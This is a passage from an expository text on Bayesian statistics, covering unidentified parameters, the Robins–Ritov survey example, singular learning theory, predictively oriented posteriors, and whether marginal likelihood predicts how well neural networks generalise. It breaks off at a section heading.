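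He then simulated 200 data sets of 2,000 people in which the groups differed by 7 points. With uniform priors, the identified model had a typical error of 6.4 points. With a rough prior that both tests were fairly accurate, its error fell to 2.1 points and the unidentified model's error was 1.9 points, so the prior mattered far more than identification.

The rough prior did not always help so much. In another setting, with an overall rate of 15%, the unidentified model with the rough prior had a smaller error than the identified model with uniform priors (7.6 points versus 13.3), but its 80% intervals contained the truth only 4% of the time, compared with only 23% for the identified model. When Gustafson averaged over many possible differences between the groups, including large ones, the identified model did about as well as the unidentified one or better.

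### The example of Robins and Ritov

In the cases so far, the likelihood contained little or no information about the parameter. James Robins and Ya'acov Ritov published an example in 1997 in which a simple method estimates a quantity well, but a Bayesian who relies on the likelihood does not.

Suppose we know many traits $x$ of every person in a survey and want to estimate the share of the population that would answer yes to a question. Asking is expensive, so we ask each person with a probability $s(x)$ that we choose. Let $\theta(x)$ be the unknown probability that someone with traits $x$ would answer yes. In *Robins and Wasserman Respond to a Nobel Prize Winner*, Robins and Wasserman (2012) suggest imagining 100,000 traits and 1,000 people, in which case nobody in the survey closely resembles anybody else.

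Write $r_i=1$ if we ask person $i$ and $r_i=0$ if we don't, and let $y_i$ be 1 for yes and 0 for no. The likelihood is

$$\prod_i s(x_i)^{r_i}\big(1-s(x_i)\big)^{1-r_i}\;\theta(x_i)^{r_iy_i}\big(1-\theta(x_i)\big)^{r_i(1-y_i)}.$$

We know every sampling probability $s(x_i)$, so the factors that contain them are constants and cancel in Bayes' rule. Unless the prior connects $\theta$ with $s$, the posterior is the same as if we had never known these probabilities.

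*The Bayesian Analysis of Complex, High-Dimensional Models* (Ritov, Bickel and colleagues, 2012) gives an example of what this loses. Half the population has a sampling probability of 3/4 and the other half 1/4, in a pattern too intricate to guess from people's traits. In one world, everyone has a 5/8 chance of answering yes. In the other, each person's chance of answering yes equals their sampling probability, so the share of yes answers across the whole population is 1/2. The table shows average results for a survey of 1,000 people.

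| | Asked | Yes, if everyone's chance is 5/8 | Yes, if chance equals sampling probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling probability 3/4 | 375 | 234 | 281 |
| Sampling probability 1/4 | 125 | 78 | 31 |
| Total | 500 | 312 | 312 |

The totals match, and someone who doesn't know the sampling probabilities can't tell the worlds apart. Someone who does know them can use the *Horvitz–Thompson estimator*, which divides each yes by the probability of asking that person:

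$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{r_iy_i}{s(x_i)}.$$

Each yes from a person with a sampling probability of 1/4 counts four times, because on average it also represents three similar people we didn't ask. In the second world, 281 divided by 3/4 is about 375, and 31 divided by 1/4 is about 125. The total is about 500 out of 1,000, or 1/2, which is the correct value. The same calculation gives 5/8 in the first world. Neither calculation requires estimating $\theta(x)$ for anyone. The standard error is about 3.6 percentage points in the first world and 2.7 in the second.

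The posterior depends on the prior. Suppose we divide the population into a million kinds of people and give each kind's $\theta$ an independent uniform prior. This implies that the population average is 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.0003, so 500 answers can barely shift it, even though the prior seems to express ignorance. *From Thomas Bayes to Big Data* (Ritov, 2025) objects more generally that a prior that treats thousands of parameters as similar and unrelated implies that any large group of them has almost the same average as any other, which few people would knowingly commit to. If we instead let the kinds share an unknown common average, the posterior will settle near 5/8 in both worlds, which is wrong in one of them.

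Robins and Ritov proved that an estimator that ignores the sampling probabilities cannot be *uniformly consistent*, so no sample size guarantees that its error is small for every possible $\theta(x)$. A Bayesian can accept this and reply that the failures occur where the prior puts very little probability. The large number of parameters weakens this reply, because two people with nearly the same beliefs about each parameter can disagree completely about which combinations have negligible probability.

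### Bayesian answers

The economist Christopher Sims defended the Bayesian approach. According to Robins and Wasserman, he proposed replacing the data with the weighted values $r_iy_i/s(x_i)$ and modeling those, which gives a posterior close to the Horvitz–Thompson estimate. They report that he also argued that $\theta(x)$ should be smooth, so that similar people give similar answers. They reply that smoothness can't help with 100,000 traits unless it is so extreme that it causes serious bias. They agree that modeling the weighted values works, as does a prior for $\theta$ carefully built around the sampling probabilities, but they call both "frequentist pursuit". They see no point in using a prior if the only reason for it is that it reproduces the frequentist answer.

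It matters whether beliefs about $\theta$ would naturally depend on $s$. Ritov and colleagues imagine a university survey whose designers set the sampling probabilities from everything they know about the students. A statistician who wants to know only how many students are firstborn has no evident reason to change their mind about who is firstborn after learning those probabilities. But people often design surveys around traits that affect the answers. Simpson (2022), in *On that example of Robins and Ritov*, mentions questions on which old and young people disagree, when old people are also more likely to answer the phone. Someone who suspects such a connection has an honest reason to include $s$ in the model.

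They also don't need to model all 100,000 traits. Whether we ask a person depends on their traits only through $s(x)$, so it is enough to learn how the share of yes answers varies with $s$, using a regression with one predictor, and then average over the population. Predictive scores can show that this regression is needed. In the second world, forecasts that use $s$ beat a constant forecast of 5/8 by 0.099 nats per answer, or about 50 nats over 500 answers. Both the marginal likelihood and leave-one-out cross-validation would strongly favour the model that uses $s$, but only if it were among the models being compared.

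Simpson instead leaves the prior alone. He computes the ordinary posterior, uses it to predict the answers in imaginary repetitions of the whole survey, including the random choice of whom to ask, and then lets the imaginary survey grow. With the actual counts substituted, the result resembles the Horvitz–Thompson estimate, but only if the prior is vague. He argues that this is still Bayesian, because a posterior describes the data and we always need outside information to connect it with a population. He uses numerical answers and a prior $N(0,\tau^2)$ for the mean of each kind of person. When we have one answer from each kind, his estimate is the weighted one multiplied by $\tau^2/(1+\tau^2)$, which is 0.99 if $\tau=10$ but only 0.5 if $\tau=1$. Harmeling and Toussaint (2007), in *Bayesian Estimators for Robins-Ritov's Problem*, had earlier constructed likelihood-based estimators by extending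 the model of how the data arise.

Ritov argued in 2025 that Bayesian methods can succeed in such problems, but only with priors that no longer represent anyone's beliefs. One sign of this is that different questions about the same data may need different priors. The criticism seems fair for a prior designed to reproduce a known answer, but it is less persuasive against the regression on $s$, where the analyst only has to believe that the survey's designers might have known something relevant.

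### How many parameters does the forecast depend on?

When some parameters aren't identified, the earlier formula for expected regret fails. It contains the logarithm of the determinant of the Fisher information, and that determinant is zero if the parameters can change in some direction without changing the distribution of the data. Sumio Watanabe's *singular learning theory* gives a formula that still works.

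Let $L$ be the lowest average log loss per observation that any parameter value can achieve. The marginal likelihood averages over the prior, and after $n$ observations the main contribution comes from parameter values whose average loss is within about $1/n$ of $L$. So we need to know how much prior probability those values have. In an ordinary model with $d$ identified parameters, they form a small ball around the truth with a radius proportional to $1/\sqrt n$, and its volume shrinks like $n^{-d/2}$. Watanabe showed that in a much wider class of models the volume shrinks roughly like $n^{-\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is the *learning coefficient*. On average, then,

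$$-\log m(x)\approx nL+\lambda\log n.$$

As before, the expected log loss on the next observation is the increase in this total when $n$ goes up by one, about $L+\lambda/n$. The same $\lambda$ therefore appears in the scores of both the prior predictive and the posterior predictive. In an ordinary model $\lambda=d/2$, which agrees with the earlier results.

Suppose the data come from $N(ab,1)$ and the true value of $ab$ is zero. With two parameters, $d/2=1$. But the average loss exceeds $L$ by only $(ab)^2/2$, which is tiny whenever either parameter is close to zero, so the values that fit well form a cross along the two axes. If the prior is uniform on the square where $a$ and $b$ lie between −1 and 1, the region where $|ab|<0.01$ takes up 5.6% of the square, compared with 0.008% for a circle of radius 0.01. The area of the cross shrinks roughly in proportion to its width, which is why $\lambda=1/2$.

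The next table compares this model's expected regret with that of a model in which we measure $a$ and $b$ separately. Both parameters are truly zero in the second model, and all the priors are $N(0,1)$.

| Observations | Regret for $N(ab,1)$ (nats) | Regret with $a$ and $b$ measured separately (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0 | 3.6 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 8.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.6 | 12.8 |

The regret for $N(ab,1)$ grows slightly more slowly than $\frac12\log n$, because the full formula also subtracts $\log\log n$ where the two arms of the cross meet. The Bayesian information criterion, a popular approximation to the marginal likelihood, counts both parameters, so its penalty is $\log n$. At 10,000 observations, that is 4.6 nats more than $\frac12\log n$.

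A model can have many parameters and still predict well after little data, provided that its forecasts depend on few of them. But this also makes the parameters harder to estimate. The model $N(ab,1)$ has a small regret because so many pairs $(a,b)$ fit equally well, which is also why we can't learn $a$. With identical priors on $a$ and $b$, the posterior probability that $a$ is the one closer to zero is 1/2 after any number of observations.

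### A prior for limited data

The learning coefficient describes large samples, but when parameters are weakly identified, realistic samples may be too small for it to apply. In *Maximizing the information learned from finite data selects a simple model*, Mattingly, Transtrum and colleagues (2018) therefore choose a prior for the experiment at hand. Like Bernardo, they maximise the mutual information between the parameters and the data, but for a single run of the experiment instead of infinitely many.

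Suppose we know that a mean lies between −1 and 1 and will measure it once, with a noise variance of 1. Jeffreys' prior is uniform on this interval and gives an expected information gain of 0.14 nats. The prior that maximises the expected gain puts half its probability on −1 and half on 1, which raises the gain to 0.34 nats. One noisy measurement gives some indication of which end the mean is near, but it can't reliably pick out values in between. As measurements become more precise, the best prior spreads its probability over more points, and in the limit it approaches Jeffreys' prior.

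Mattingly and colleagues find that when a model has several parameters, this prior puts its weight on the edges of the parameter space in directions that the data barely constrain. These edges are often simpler models. For example, if a signal is the sum of two exponential decays, both decay at the same rate along one edge, so a single rate describes them. The prior thus keeps only the parameters that the experiment can measure. The authors criticize Jeffreys' prior because, in models with many parameters that the experiment can't measure, directions with no visible effect on the data can dominate it and distort conclusions about the parameters we can learn.

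This prior also guards against bad forecasts. In the example with one measurement, its regret is at most 0.34 nats for any mean in the interval, compared with 0.39 for the uniform prior. But it is hard to defend as a statement of belief. It gives no probability to a mean of zero, so an analyst who kept it could never conclude that the mean is zero. It also depends on the size of the experiment, so two laboratories that plan to take different numbers of measurements would start with different priors for the same physical quantity. The prior is better understood as a way to choose a model that suits a limited amount of data, and the analyst should replace it when more data become available.

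## Which goal does the posterior serve when the model is wrong?

Suppose half our data come from $N(-2,1)$ and half from $N(2,1)$, and we model them all as $N(\theta,1)$. No value of $\theta$ gives this distribution, so the model is misspecified. With a flat prior, the posterior after $n$ observations is $N(\bar x,1/n)$. After 1,000 observations it is centered close to zero with a standard deviation of 0.03, so our forecast for the next observation is nearly $N(0,1)$. This forecast gives a 68% probability to values between −1 and 1, but only 16% of the data fall there.

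More data won't help, because the posterior under a wrong model concentrates on the value of $\theta$ whose distribution has the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true one (White, Bandy and Portone, 2025, *Inference in the presence of model-form uncertainties*). This value, here zero, has the best expected log score of any single value. The posterior is also too narrow, because its width depends on the assumed variance of 1 while the data have a variance of 5. In large samples, the 95% interval for $\theta$ therefore contains zero only about 62% of the time.

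### Averaging before or after the logarithm

Jacob and colleagues' description of the posterior as a compromise between data and prior helps to explain the bad forecast. Let $Q$ be any distribution for $\theta$, with density $q$. For independent observations, the ordinary posterior is the $Q$ that minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^n\int-\log f(x_i\mid\theta)\,q(\theta)\,d\theta+\mathrm{KL}(Q,\pi).$$

The first term is the log loss of individual parameter values, averaged over $Q$, and the second is a penalty for moving away from the prior. By Bayes' rule, the two terms add up to the divergence of $Q$ from the posterior, minus $\log m(x)$. The divergence is zero only when $Q$ is the posterior, so the posterior minimizes the sum. As $n$ grows, the first term grows and the penalty matters less, so the posterior concentrates on the parameter value with the lowest average loss.

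McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, propose minimising the log loss of the averaged forecast instead, with the same penalty:

$$\sum_{i=1}^n-\log\int f(x_i\mid\theta)\,q(\theta)\,d\theta+\mathrm{KL}(Q,\pi).$$

The second formula differs from the first only in having the average over $\theta$ inside the logarithm. In the first, each value of $\theta$ has to forecast all the data well on its own, but in the second, a value that forecasts half the data badly can still be useful if another value forecasts that half well.

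The table compares two candidates for $Q$ in the two-cluster example. It gives the expected loss per observation in nats, without the penalty.

| Distribution for $\theta$ | Average loss of individual values | Loss of the averaged forecast |
|---|---|---|
| All at 0 | 3.42 | 3.42 |
| Half at −2 and half at 2 | 5.42 | 2.05 |

Under the ordinary criterion, $\theta=0$ scores better than the split by 2 nats per observation, but under the predictive criterion the split scores better by 1.37 nats. No forecast can do better than the split, since it is the true distribution. With finite data, the penalty gives the predictively oriented posterior some width around −2 and 2.

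The first term of the new criterion is also the log loss of a model in which every observation has its own $\theta$, drawn from $Q$. So to forecast two future observations, we have to draw a new $\theta$ for each, which gives an expected joint loss of 4.10 nats. If we treated $Q$ as an ordinary posterior, with one unknown $\theta$ shared by both observations, we would forecast that they fall in the same cluster. The expected loss would then be 6.3 nats, not much better than the 6.8 we would get from $\theta=0$.

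### When does the new posterior predict better?

Averaging doesn't help with every wrong model. If the data come from $N(0,0.5^2)$ and we assume $N(\theta,1)$, our forecasts are already too wide, and averaging over $\theta$ would widen them further. McLatchie and colleagues call this misspecification trivial. They call misspecification non-trivial if some averaged forecast has a better expected score than the forecast from any single value of $\theta$.

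They prove that under non-trivial misspecification, the new posterior has a strictly better expected score than the ordinary one once there is enough data. Its score approaches the best possible for any average, so in the two-cluster example its advantage tends to 1.37 nats per observation. If the model is correct, the new posterior may predict worse, but under their main conditions the difference is at most a constant times $(\log n)/\sqrt n$.

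That last guarantee is weak. For 10,000 observations, $(\log n)/\sqrt n$ is 0.09, while the ordinary posterior's expected regret in a model with one parameter is about 0.00005 nats. The theorems also assume independent observations and, for the log score, that the average score in the sample is close to its expected value for every $Q$ at once. McLatchie and colleagues prove that the new posterior itself converges to the best $Q$ only for the case where some average of the model's distributions exactly matches the true distribution, as in the two-cluster example, but they expect convergence to hold more widely.

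Better forecasts can come with less precision about $\theta$, even when the model is right. Suppose 10,000 measurements come from $N(0,1)$ and we model them as $N(\theta,1)$. The ordinary posterior has a standard deviation of 0.01. If a posterior $Q$ has a small standard deviation $s$, its averaged forecast loses only about $s^4/4$ nats per observation, whereas the average loss from forecasting with individual values of $\theta$ rises by $s^2/2$. Balancing $ns^4/4$ against the penalty for a narrow $Q$ gives a typical standard deviation of $n^{-1/4}$, or 0.1. This posterior is ten times as wide as the ordinary one but loses only 0.000025 nats per forecast. The theorems weight the data by about $\sqrt n$ instead of $n$, which would make the posterior even wider.

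### Between the two posteriors

Cordero-Encinar, Tyukin and Duncan (2026), in *Soft Specialists*, connect the two criteria with a family of losses,

$$-\frac1\alpha\log\int f(x_i\mid\theta)^\alpha\,q(\theta)\,d\theta.$$

The criterion becomes the ordinary one as $\alpha$ tends to zero and the predictive one at $\alpha=1$. For the model $N(\theta,1)$, spreading $Q$ slightly around a single value lowers the expected loss when $\alpha$ exceeds one divided by the variance of the data. This threshold is 0.2 in the two-cluster example. If the model is correct, the threshold is exactly 1, so at $\alpha=1$ a small spread barely raises the expected loss, which is why the new posterior narrows so slowly.

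An example with two observations and three parameter values illustrates the choice. A "generalist" value gives each observation a likelihood of 0.3. One "specialist" gives 0.9 to the first observation and 0.01 to the second, and the other does the reverse. With equal prior probabilities, the ordinary posterior gives the generalist 83%, because 0.3 × 0.3 is ten times 0.9 × 0.01. The predictively oriented posterior gives the generalist only about 19% and each specialist about 40%. The preference between the generalist and the specialists switches at an $\alpha$ of about 0.56.

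An analyst could therefore choose an intermediate $\alpha$ to favour values that are individually plausible while allowing some specialisation. But someone who wants to know which single value produced both observations has no reason to favour specialised values, since each makes one of the observations very improbable.

### What does a distribution over $\theta$ now mean?

The new posterior has to satisfy the equation

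$$q(\theta)\propto\pi(\theta)\exp\left\{\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{f(x_i\mid\theta)}{p_Q(x_i)}\right\},\qquad p_Q(x_i)=\int f(x_i\mid\theta)\,q(\theta)\,d\theta.$$

In Bayes' rule, the exponent is the sum of $\log f(x_i\mid\theta)$. Here, each observation's contribution depends on how well $Q$ as a whole forecasts it. The unknown density appears on both sides of the equation, so in general we can't write it down explicitly. When a new observation arrives, we also can't find the new posterior from the old one and that observation alone, so we have to solve the equation again with all the data.

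The change in meaning matters more for estimation. Suppose the two clusters are readings of one parcel's excess weight from two scales, one reading 2 grams too low and the other 2 grams too high. The parcel's true excess weight is zero. The ordinary posterior concentrates near zero, although it forecasts the readings badly. The predictively oriented posterior gives almost no probability to values near zero. Now suppose the scales are accurate and the clusters are two kinds of parcel. The split then describes the parcels well, and zero describes neither kind. The data could be identical in both cases, so we can't tell from the predictive score which posterior is better for estimating $\theta$.

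Extra noise can also look like uncertainty about $\theta$. If the data come from $N(0,4)$ and we assume $N(\theta,1)$, the best $Q$ for prediction is $N(0,3)$, because averaging the model over it gives exactly $N(0,4)$. After 1,000 observations, we know the mean to within about 0.06, but $Q$ still has a standard deviation near 1.7. Deshpande and colleagues found that exaggerating the uncertainty about a slope could improve forecasts when a model understated the noise. The predictively oriented posterior is designed to exaggerate parameter uncertainty when doing so improves forecasts.

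McLatchie and colleagues regard the lasting spread as an advantage. They point to the Hubble tension, a conflict between the universe's measured expansion rate and the rate implied by the standard cosmological model. More of the same data would not make scientists more certain of a model that cannot explain those data, so McLatchie and colleagues think the posterior shouldn't keep narrowing either. They contrast this with the martingale posterior of Fong and colleagues, whose uncertainty disappears once we have observed the whole population.

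The objection to false confidence is convincing, but doubt about a model is different from doubt about a parameter within it. In the example with extra noise, we know the mean well and have good reason to reject the assumed variance. A wide distribution for $\theta$ combines the two, and a reader who takes it as an estimate of the mean will think we know much less about it than we do.

The spread can also suggest the wrong explanation. McLatchie and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to 5,988 putts by professional golfers to predict success from distance. The ordinary posterior concentrated on one curve, but the new posterior for the effect of distance had two peaks, and the researchers suggest that there may be two groups of golfers. The predictive score can't establish this because, for a single putt, an even mix of golfers with success rates of 0.4 and 0.8 gives the same forecast as one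 golfer with a rate of 0.6. The two peaks improve the score only because the average of two logistic curves has a different shape from a single logistic curve. One group of golfers whose success rate doesn't follow a logistic curve could produce the same result.

If we believe there are two groups, we can also model them with a mixture and use Bayes' rule to estimate each group's parameters. McLatchie and colleagues reply that this requires priors on the number of groups and their shares, and that a mixture's parameters are often hard to interpret. Their method keeps the original parameter and doesn't require the analyst to guess what is wrong with the model, so it is useful for finding problems and for forecasting before anyone has fixed them. Once we have a specific explanation for a problem, a model that includes that explanation gives a more meaningful estimate.

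### How to compute it

Versions of the criterion existed before it was named. According to McLatchie and colleagues, Masegosa in 2020 and Morningstar and colleagues in 2022 were the first to try to compute similar posteriors, but they approximated both the log loss and the distribution $Q$. Without the penalty, the criterion becomes nonparametric maximum likelihood, a much older method that estimates how $\theta$ varies between observations and often puts all the probability on a few points.

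Lai and Yao's *Predictive variational inference* (2024) restricts $Q$ to a family that is convenient to compute, such as normal distributions. It also considers a penalty for moving away from the ordinary posterior, which gives a compromise between estimation and prediction. A normal $Q$ can't split into two clusters. In the two-cluster example, the best normal $Q$ is $N(0,4)$, which gives the forecast $N(0,5)$ and an expected loss of 2.22 nats. This loss is much closer to the optimum of 2.05 than to the ordinary posterior's 3.42, but the forecast still has a single peak at zero, where few observations fall.

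McLatchie and colleagues (2025) place no such restriction on $Q$. They approximate it with a set of parameter values that move together, each influenced by how well the others forecast the data. This method requires careful tuning, and its simplest form is impractical for problems with many parameters.

McLatchie, Sharrock and colleagues (2026), in *Gibbs representations of predictively oriented posteriors*, make the calculation easier by replacing $Q$ with $m$ equally weighted copies of the parameter, $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_m$. If the data have their full weight, the joint density of the copies is

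$$q(\theta_1,\dots,\theta_m)\propto\prod_{i=1}^n\left\{\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m f(x_i\mid\theta_j)\right\}^m\prod_{j=1}^m\pi(\theta_j).$$

This density is explicit, so analysts can sample from it with standard methods. The distribution of a single copy then approximates the predictively oriented posterior. For the log score, one method alternates between two steps. It first makes $m$ replicas of each observation and distributes them at random among the copies, favouring copies that forecast the observation well. It then updates each copy by Bayes' rule, using only the replicas that copy received.

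The approximation error, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is at most a constant times the weight of the data divided by $m$. With 1,000 observations at full weight, this bound is small only with many thousands of copies. A weight of $\sqrt n$ requires far fewer copies but widens the posterior.

With 16 copies, the new posterior already had a significantly better leave-one-out log score than the ordinary posterior on crime counts from 85 regions of France in the 1830s. Drawing 4,000 samples with 256 copies took about two minutes with the alternating method and about four hours with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a standard general-purpose sampler.

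They also modelled how neutrons scatter from calcium nuclei, using a simplified model they knew to be wrong. The ordinary posterior's 68% forecast intervals contained only half of the measurements, and the new posterior gave more realistic uncertainty. Its distribution for one parameter, which describes how sharp the edge of the nucleus is, closely matched the range of 0.6 to 0.8 femtometres common in earlier estimates, while the ordinary posterior put substantial probability below that range. This is encouraging for estimation, but the criterion does not guarantee such a match, and the researchers say only that the two ranges "happen to align".

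### Forecasting whole curves

*Predictively Oriented Gaussian Process Posteriors* (Lau, Knoblauch and Sharrock, 2026) extends the idea to Gaussian processes, where the unknown is a whole curve. If the data follow two separate curves, an ordinary Gaussian process tends to fit a single curve between them, while the new version can represent both. The calculation is manageable because the loss depends only on the curve's values at the observed inputs.

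One test was to predict traffic flow on San Jose freeways from a limited number of sensors. With 200 sensors, the new version had an average log loss of 1.00 nats on held-out data, compared with 1.13 for an ordinary Gaussian process. With 275 sensors, the losses were 0.89 and 1.11. The growing gap fits the theory, since more data can't remove the loss that comes from relying on a single best curve. The two methods' central predictions were almost identical, so the improvement came from how the new version represented uncertainty.

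Lau and colleagues also compared the methods on 16 standard regression data sets. The new version usually had a lower log loss. One of the largest gains was on a set of 45,730 protein measurements, where the loss fell from 1.06 to 0.64 nats. The new version made no difference on two of the smaller data sets, where further analysis suggested that the ordinary model was already reasonably accurate.

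These results don't isolate the effect of moving the average inside the logarithm, because in the new version Lau and colleagues also choose the noise variance using separate validation data. They need this step because $Q$ and the noise can explain the same variation. If they fitted both on the same data, the noise variance could shrink to zero while $Q$ reproduced the training points.

### One experiment or many observations?

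Engineers often have many measurements from one run of an experiment and must decide which to forecast together. White and colleagues score them all jointly. In one example, they fitted a straight line to 40 noisy points on the curve $2x^p+1$, where $p$ could be as high as 3. As the curve bent more, their posterior widened, while the ordinary posterior kept the same width. They conclude that their method adapts to how wrong the model is.

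The joint score makes that explanation doubtful. Under this score, a single $\theta$ generates all 40 points, so the data affect $Q$ only through their joint likelihood, as in Bayes' rule. When the noise variance is known, the shape of this likelihood depends on which line fits best but not on how badly it fits. The widening must therefore come from a conflict with the prior. The slope's prior had mean 3 and standard deviation 1, while the best-fitting line for $p=3$ has a slope of about 7. If White and colleagues had centred the prior on the best-fitting line each time, $Q$ would have kept the same width however much the data curved. To respond to the poor fit itself, the method would have to score the points separately or use repeated runs.

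Their second example models a contaminant spreading through porous ground. They added parameters to represent uncertain physics and estimated these together with the original ones. They report better forecasts of uncertainty and less biased parameter estimates than with standard inference. Here the predictive criterion may help estimation because the added parameters absorb model errors that would otherwise bias the original parameters.

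### Ensembles of language models

Cordero-Encinar and colleagues apply their intermediate criterion to language models, whose training data may contain conflicting instructions about when to help or refuse. They train several *adapters*, small sets of weights added to the same fixed model, instead of fitting one model to all the examples. When $\alpha$ is above zero, each example has more influence on the adapters that already give its answer a high probability, so the adapters tend to specialise.

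In one experiment, ten adapters were trained for each of three small language models. The table shows how much the adapters disagreed about refusing requests, measured by the variance of their refusal rates on borderline requests and on clearly harmful ones.

| Model | Borderline, $\alpha=0$ | Borderline, $\alpha=0.8$ | Harmful, $\alpha=0$ | Harmful, $\alpha=0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 0.054 | 0.118 | 0.050 | 0.052 |
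| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.045 | 0.096 | 0.020 | 0.022 |
| Nemotron-3-8B | 0.060 | 0.141 | 0.047 | 0.046 |

Disagreement roughly doubled on the borderline requests and hardly changed on the harmful ones, so it could help identify requests on which the training examples conflict. Average refusal rates on the borderline requests also rose (from 23% to 30% for Phi-3-mini, for example), so the ensembles differed in more than their uncertainty. The individual adapter weights are not physical quantities that anyone wants to estimate, so losing the ordinary interpretation of $\theta$ matters much less here than in the neutron experiment.

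## Which score says how well a neural network will generalise?

Hardly anyone wants to know the value of a particular weight in a neural network. A network turns an input, such as a photograph, into a forecast, such as a probability for each possible label. It does this with layers of simple units connected by adjustable weights, and many different sets of weights give exactly the same forecasts. If a layer has ten units, we can arrange them in any of 3,628,800 orders, moving their weights with them, without changing any output. If the units are of the common *ReLU* type, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise, we can also double the weights entering a unit and halve those leaving it. The weights are therefore not identified, a situation that singular learning theory describes.

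Users want a network to *generalise*, meaning to forecast well on inputs it was not trained on. This is a prediction problem, and we can test it directly by scoring the network on held-out data. Many researchers have nevertheless chosen networks by their marginal likelihood.

### Choosing a network without held-out data

A designer has to choose an *architecture* (the number, type and size of the layers) and *hyperparameters* (settings such as the width of the prior on the weights). Designers usually train a network for each combination and compare the results on a validation set. With five hyperparameters and ten values of each, this takes 100,000 training runs, and the validation data can't be used for training.

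In 1992 David MacKay proposed choosing them by marginal likelihood instead, in what he called the evidence framework. The integral over all the weights is intractable, so he used the *Laplace approximation*, which replaces the posterior with a normal distribution centred on the fitted weights $\hat w$. If the prior on each of the $k$ weights is $N(0,1/\lambda)$, then

$$\log m(x)\approx\log f(x\mid\hat w)-\frac\lambda2\|\hat w\|^2+\frac k2\log\lambda-\frac12\log\det(H+\lambda I).$$

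Here $\lambda$ is the *prior precision*, and $H$ measures how sharply the log loss on the training data curves around $\hat w$. The first term rewards a good fit and the second penalises large weights. The last two terms together are the log of the posterior's volume relative to the prior's, which MacKay called the Occam factor. They add almost no penalty for a weight that the data leave undetermined, but a large penalty for one that the data determine far more precisely than the prior did.

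This calculation uses only the training data. We can differentiate the result with respect to each hyperparameter, so we can adjust thousands in a single training run. According to *Automatic Laplace Collapsed Sampling* (2026), MacKay's method is now the standard way to set the hyperparameters of a Gaussian process. University of Edinburgh course notes present the marginal likelihood as a score to use in place of cross-validation. In 2021 Immer and colleagues extended the method to much larger networks and recommended it for choosing between architectures after training.

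### Testing a prior or choosing a trained network

*Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues, 2022) argues that this recommendation confuses two tasks. The marginal likelihood measures how probable the training data were under the prior, whereas someone choosing a trained network wants to know how probable new data are under the posterior.

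The first task, comparing theories as they stood before the data, is sometimes the right one. In the early twentieth century, astronomers tried to explain irregularities in Mercury's orbit by an unseen planet, orbiting debris or a change to Newton's law of gravity. These explanations could have fitted many other orbits too, but general relativity could not. Jefferys and Berger showed in 1991 that general relativity therefore has a much higher marginal likelihood. Here we are not interested in how well each theory would forecast Mercury's position after we had adjusted it to fit.

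To show how the two tasks can conflict, Lotfi and colleagues generated 100 noisy points from a curve made of nine pairs of sine and cosine waves. They fitted one model with all nine pairs and another with only the first three.

| Score (nats) | Three pairs | Nine pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Log marginal likelihood of all 100 points | 53.8 | 28.9 |
| Joint log score after training on 85 points | 11.5 | 28.9 |

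The larger model forecast better after about 50 points, but its marginal likelihood stayed lower until there were 297. Van Erven and colleagues found the same delay in forecasting the text of a novel. Here the delay was largely due to the prior, which gave every wave's coefficients a standard deviation of 1, when the true value for the ninth pair was 1/81. With a prior that matched the true values, the nine-wave model did about as well as the better of the other two on both scores.

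One could take this as a defence of the marginal likelihood, since it revealed a real fault in the prior. MacKay similarly advised looking for a better model when marginal likelihood and generalisation disagree. Lotfi and colleagues accept that a good prior would reduce the problem, but point out that people compare models precisely when they don't know which prior is reasonable. Unlike Gelman and his co-authors, they don't regard the marginal likelihood's sensitivity to the prior as a fault. They object only to using the marginal likelihood to predict generalisation.

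### Is fast learning evidence?

By the chain rule, the log marginal likelihood is the area under a *learning curve*, which plots the log score on each new observation against the number already seen. Lyle, Schut and colleagues (2020), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Training Speed and Model Selection*, used this to estimate the marginal likelihood from how quickly a model learns. They confirmed the connection for linear models and infinitely wide networks, and found encouraging evidence for ordinary networks. They suggest this connection may help explain why the standard training method tends to find weights that generalise. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) reports that the estimate is accurate enough to be useful for choosing models.

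However, the area depends on where the curve starts as well as how fast it rises. Of the three analysts who measured a quantity 100 times, the one with the vague prior improved fastest but had the lowest marginal likelihood. Lotfi and colleagues use a similar example to argue against Lyle and colleagues' claim that models that train faster have a higher marginal likelihood.

Fast learning doesn't guarantee good final forecasts either. Lotfi and colleagues trained six networks on sets of 250 to 45,000 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. GoogLeNet ranked above ResNet-18 with few training images but below it with many. Across the six networks, the approximate marginal likelihood correlated positively with the log score on test images for small training sets, but negatively for larger ones.

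### Underfitting and overfitting

Choosing hyperparameters by marginal likelihood can make a model too simple. Suppose the best weights are large, some small weights fit moderately well, and those in between fit badly. A prior centred on zero has to be wide to include the best weights, but it then also covers the bad ones, which lowers the marginal likelihood (the likelihood averaged over the prior). A narrow prior therefore has a higher marginal likelihood, even though it practically excludes the best weights. With enough data, the best weights fit so much better than the rest that the problem disappears.

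The opposite error occurs when we tune the prior too freely. For the coin that landed heads seven times in ten, we can raise the log marginal likelihood from −7.19 nats to −6.11, the highest value any prior can give, by moving all the prior probability to $\theta=0.7$. This amounts to picking the best-fitting value and treating it as the truth.

Lotfi and colleagues produced this kind of overfitting in a Gaussian process, whose prior consists of a mean curve and a rule for how the data vary around it. They used a small neural network as the mean curve and tuned its weights to maximise the marginal likelihood of 50 points. The model fitted those points closely, but its forecasts beyond them were wrong and very confident. An ordinary Gaussian process trained on the same points gave reasonable forecasts with suitable uncertainty. The Occam factor could not prevent the overfitting because it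 doesn't depend on the mean curve.

*PAC-Bayes*, a branch of learning theory, offers only partial protection. It gives upper limits on the expected loss on new data, and in 2016 Germain and colleagues proved one that falls as the marginal likelihood rises. But this limit holds only for a prior chosen before seeing the data. To compare several priors, we have to loosen it by an amount that grows with the logarithm of their number, and tuning a continuous hyperparameter means comparing infinitely many. The limit also applies to the average loss of single draws from the posterior, whereas users usually average the forecasts first. These two losses can be far apart, as we saw with the predictively oriented posteriors.

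### Twenty-five image classifiers

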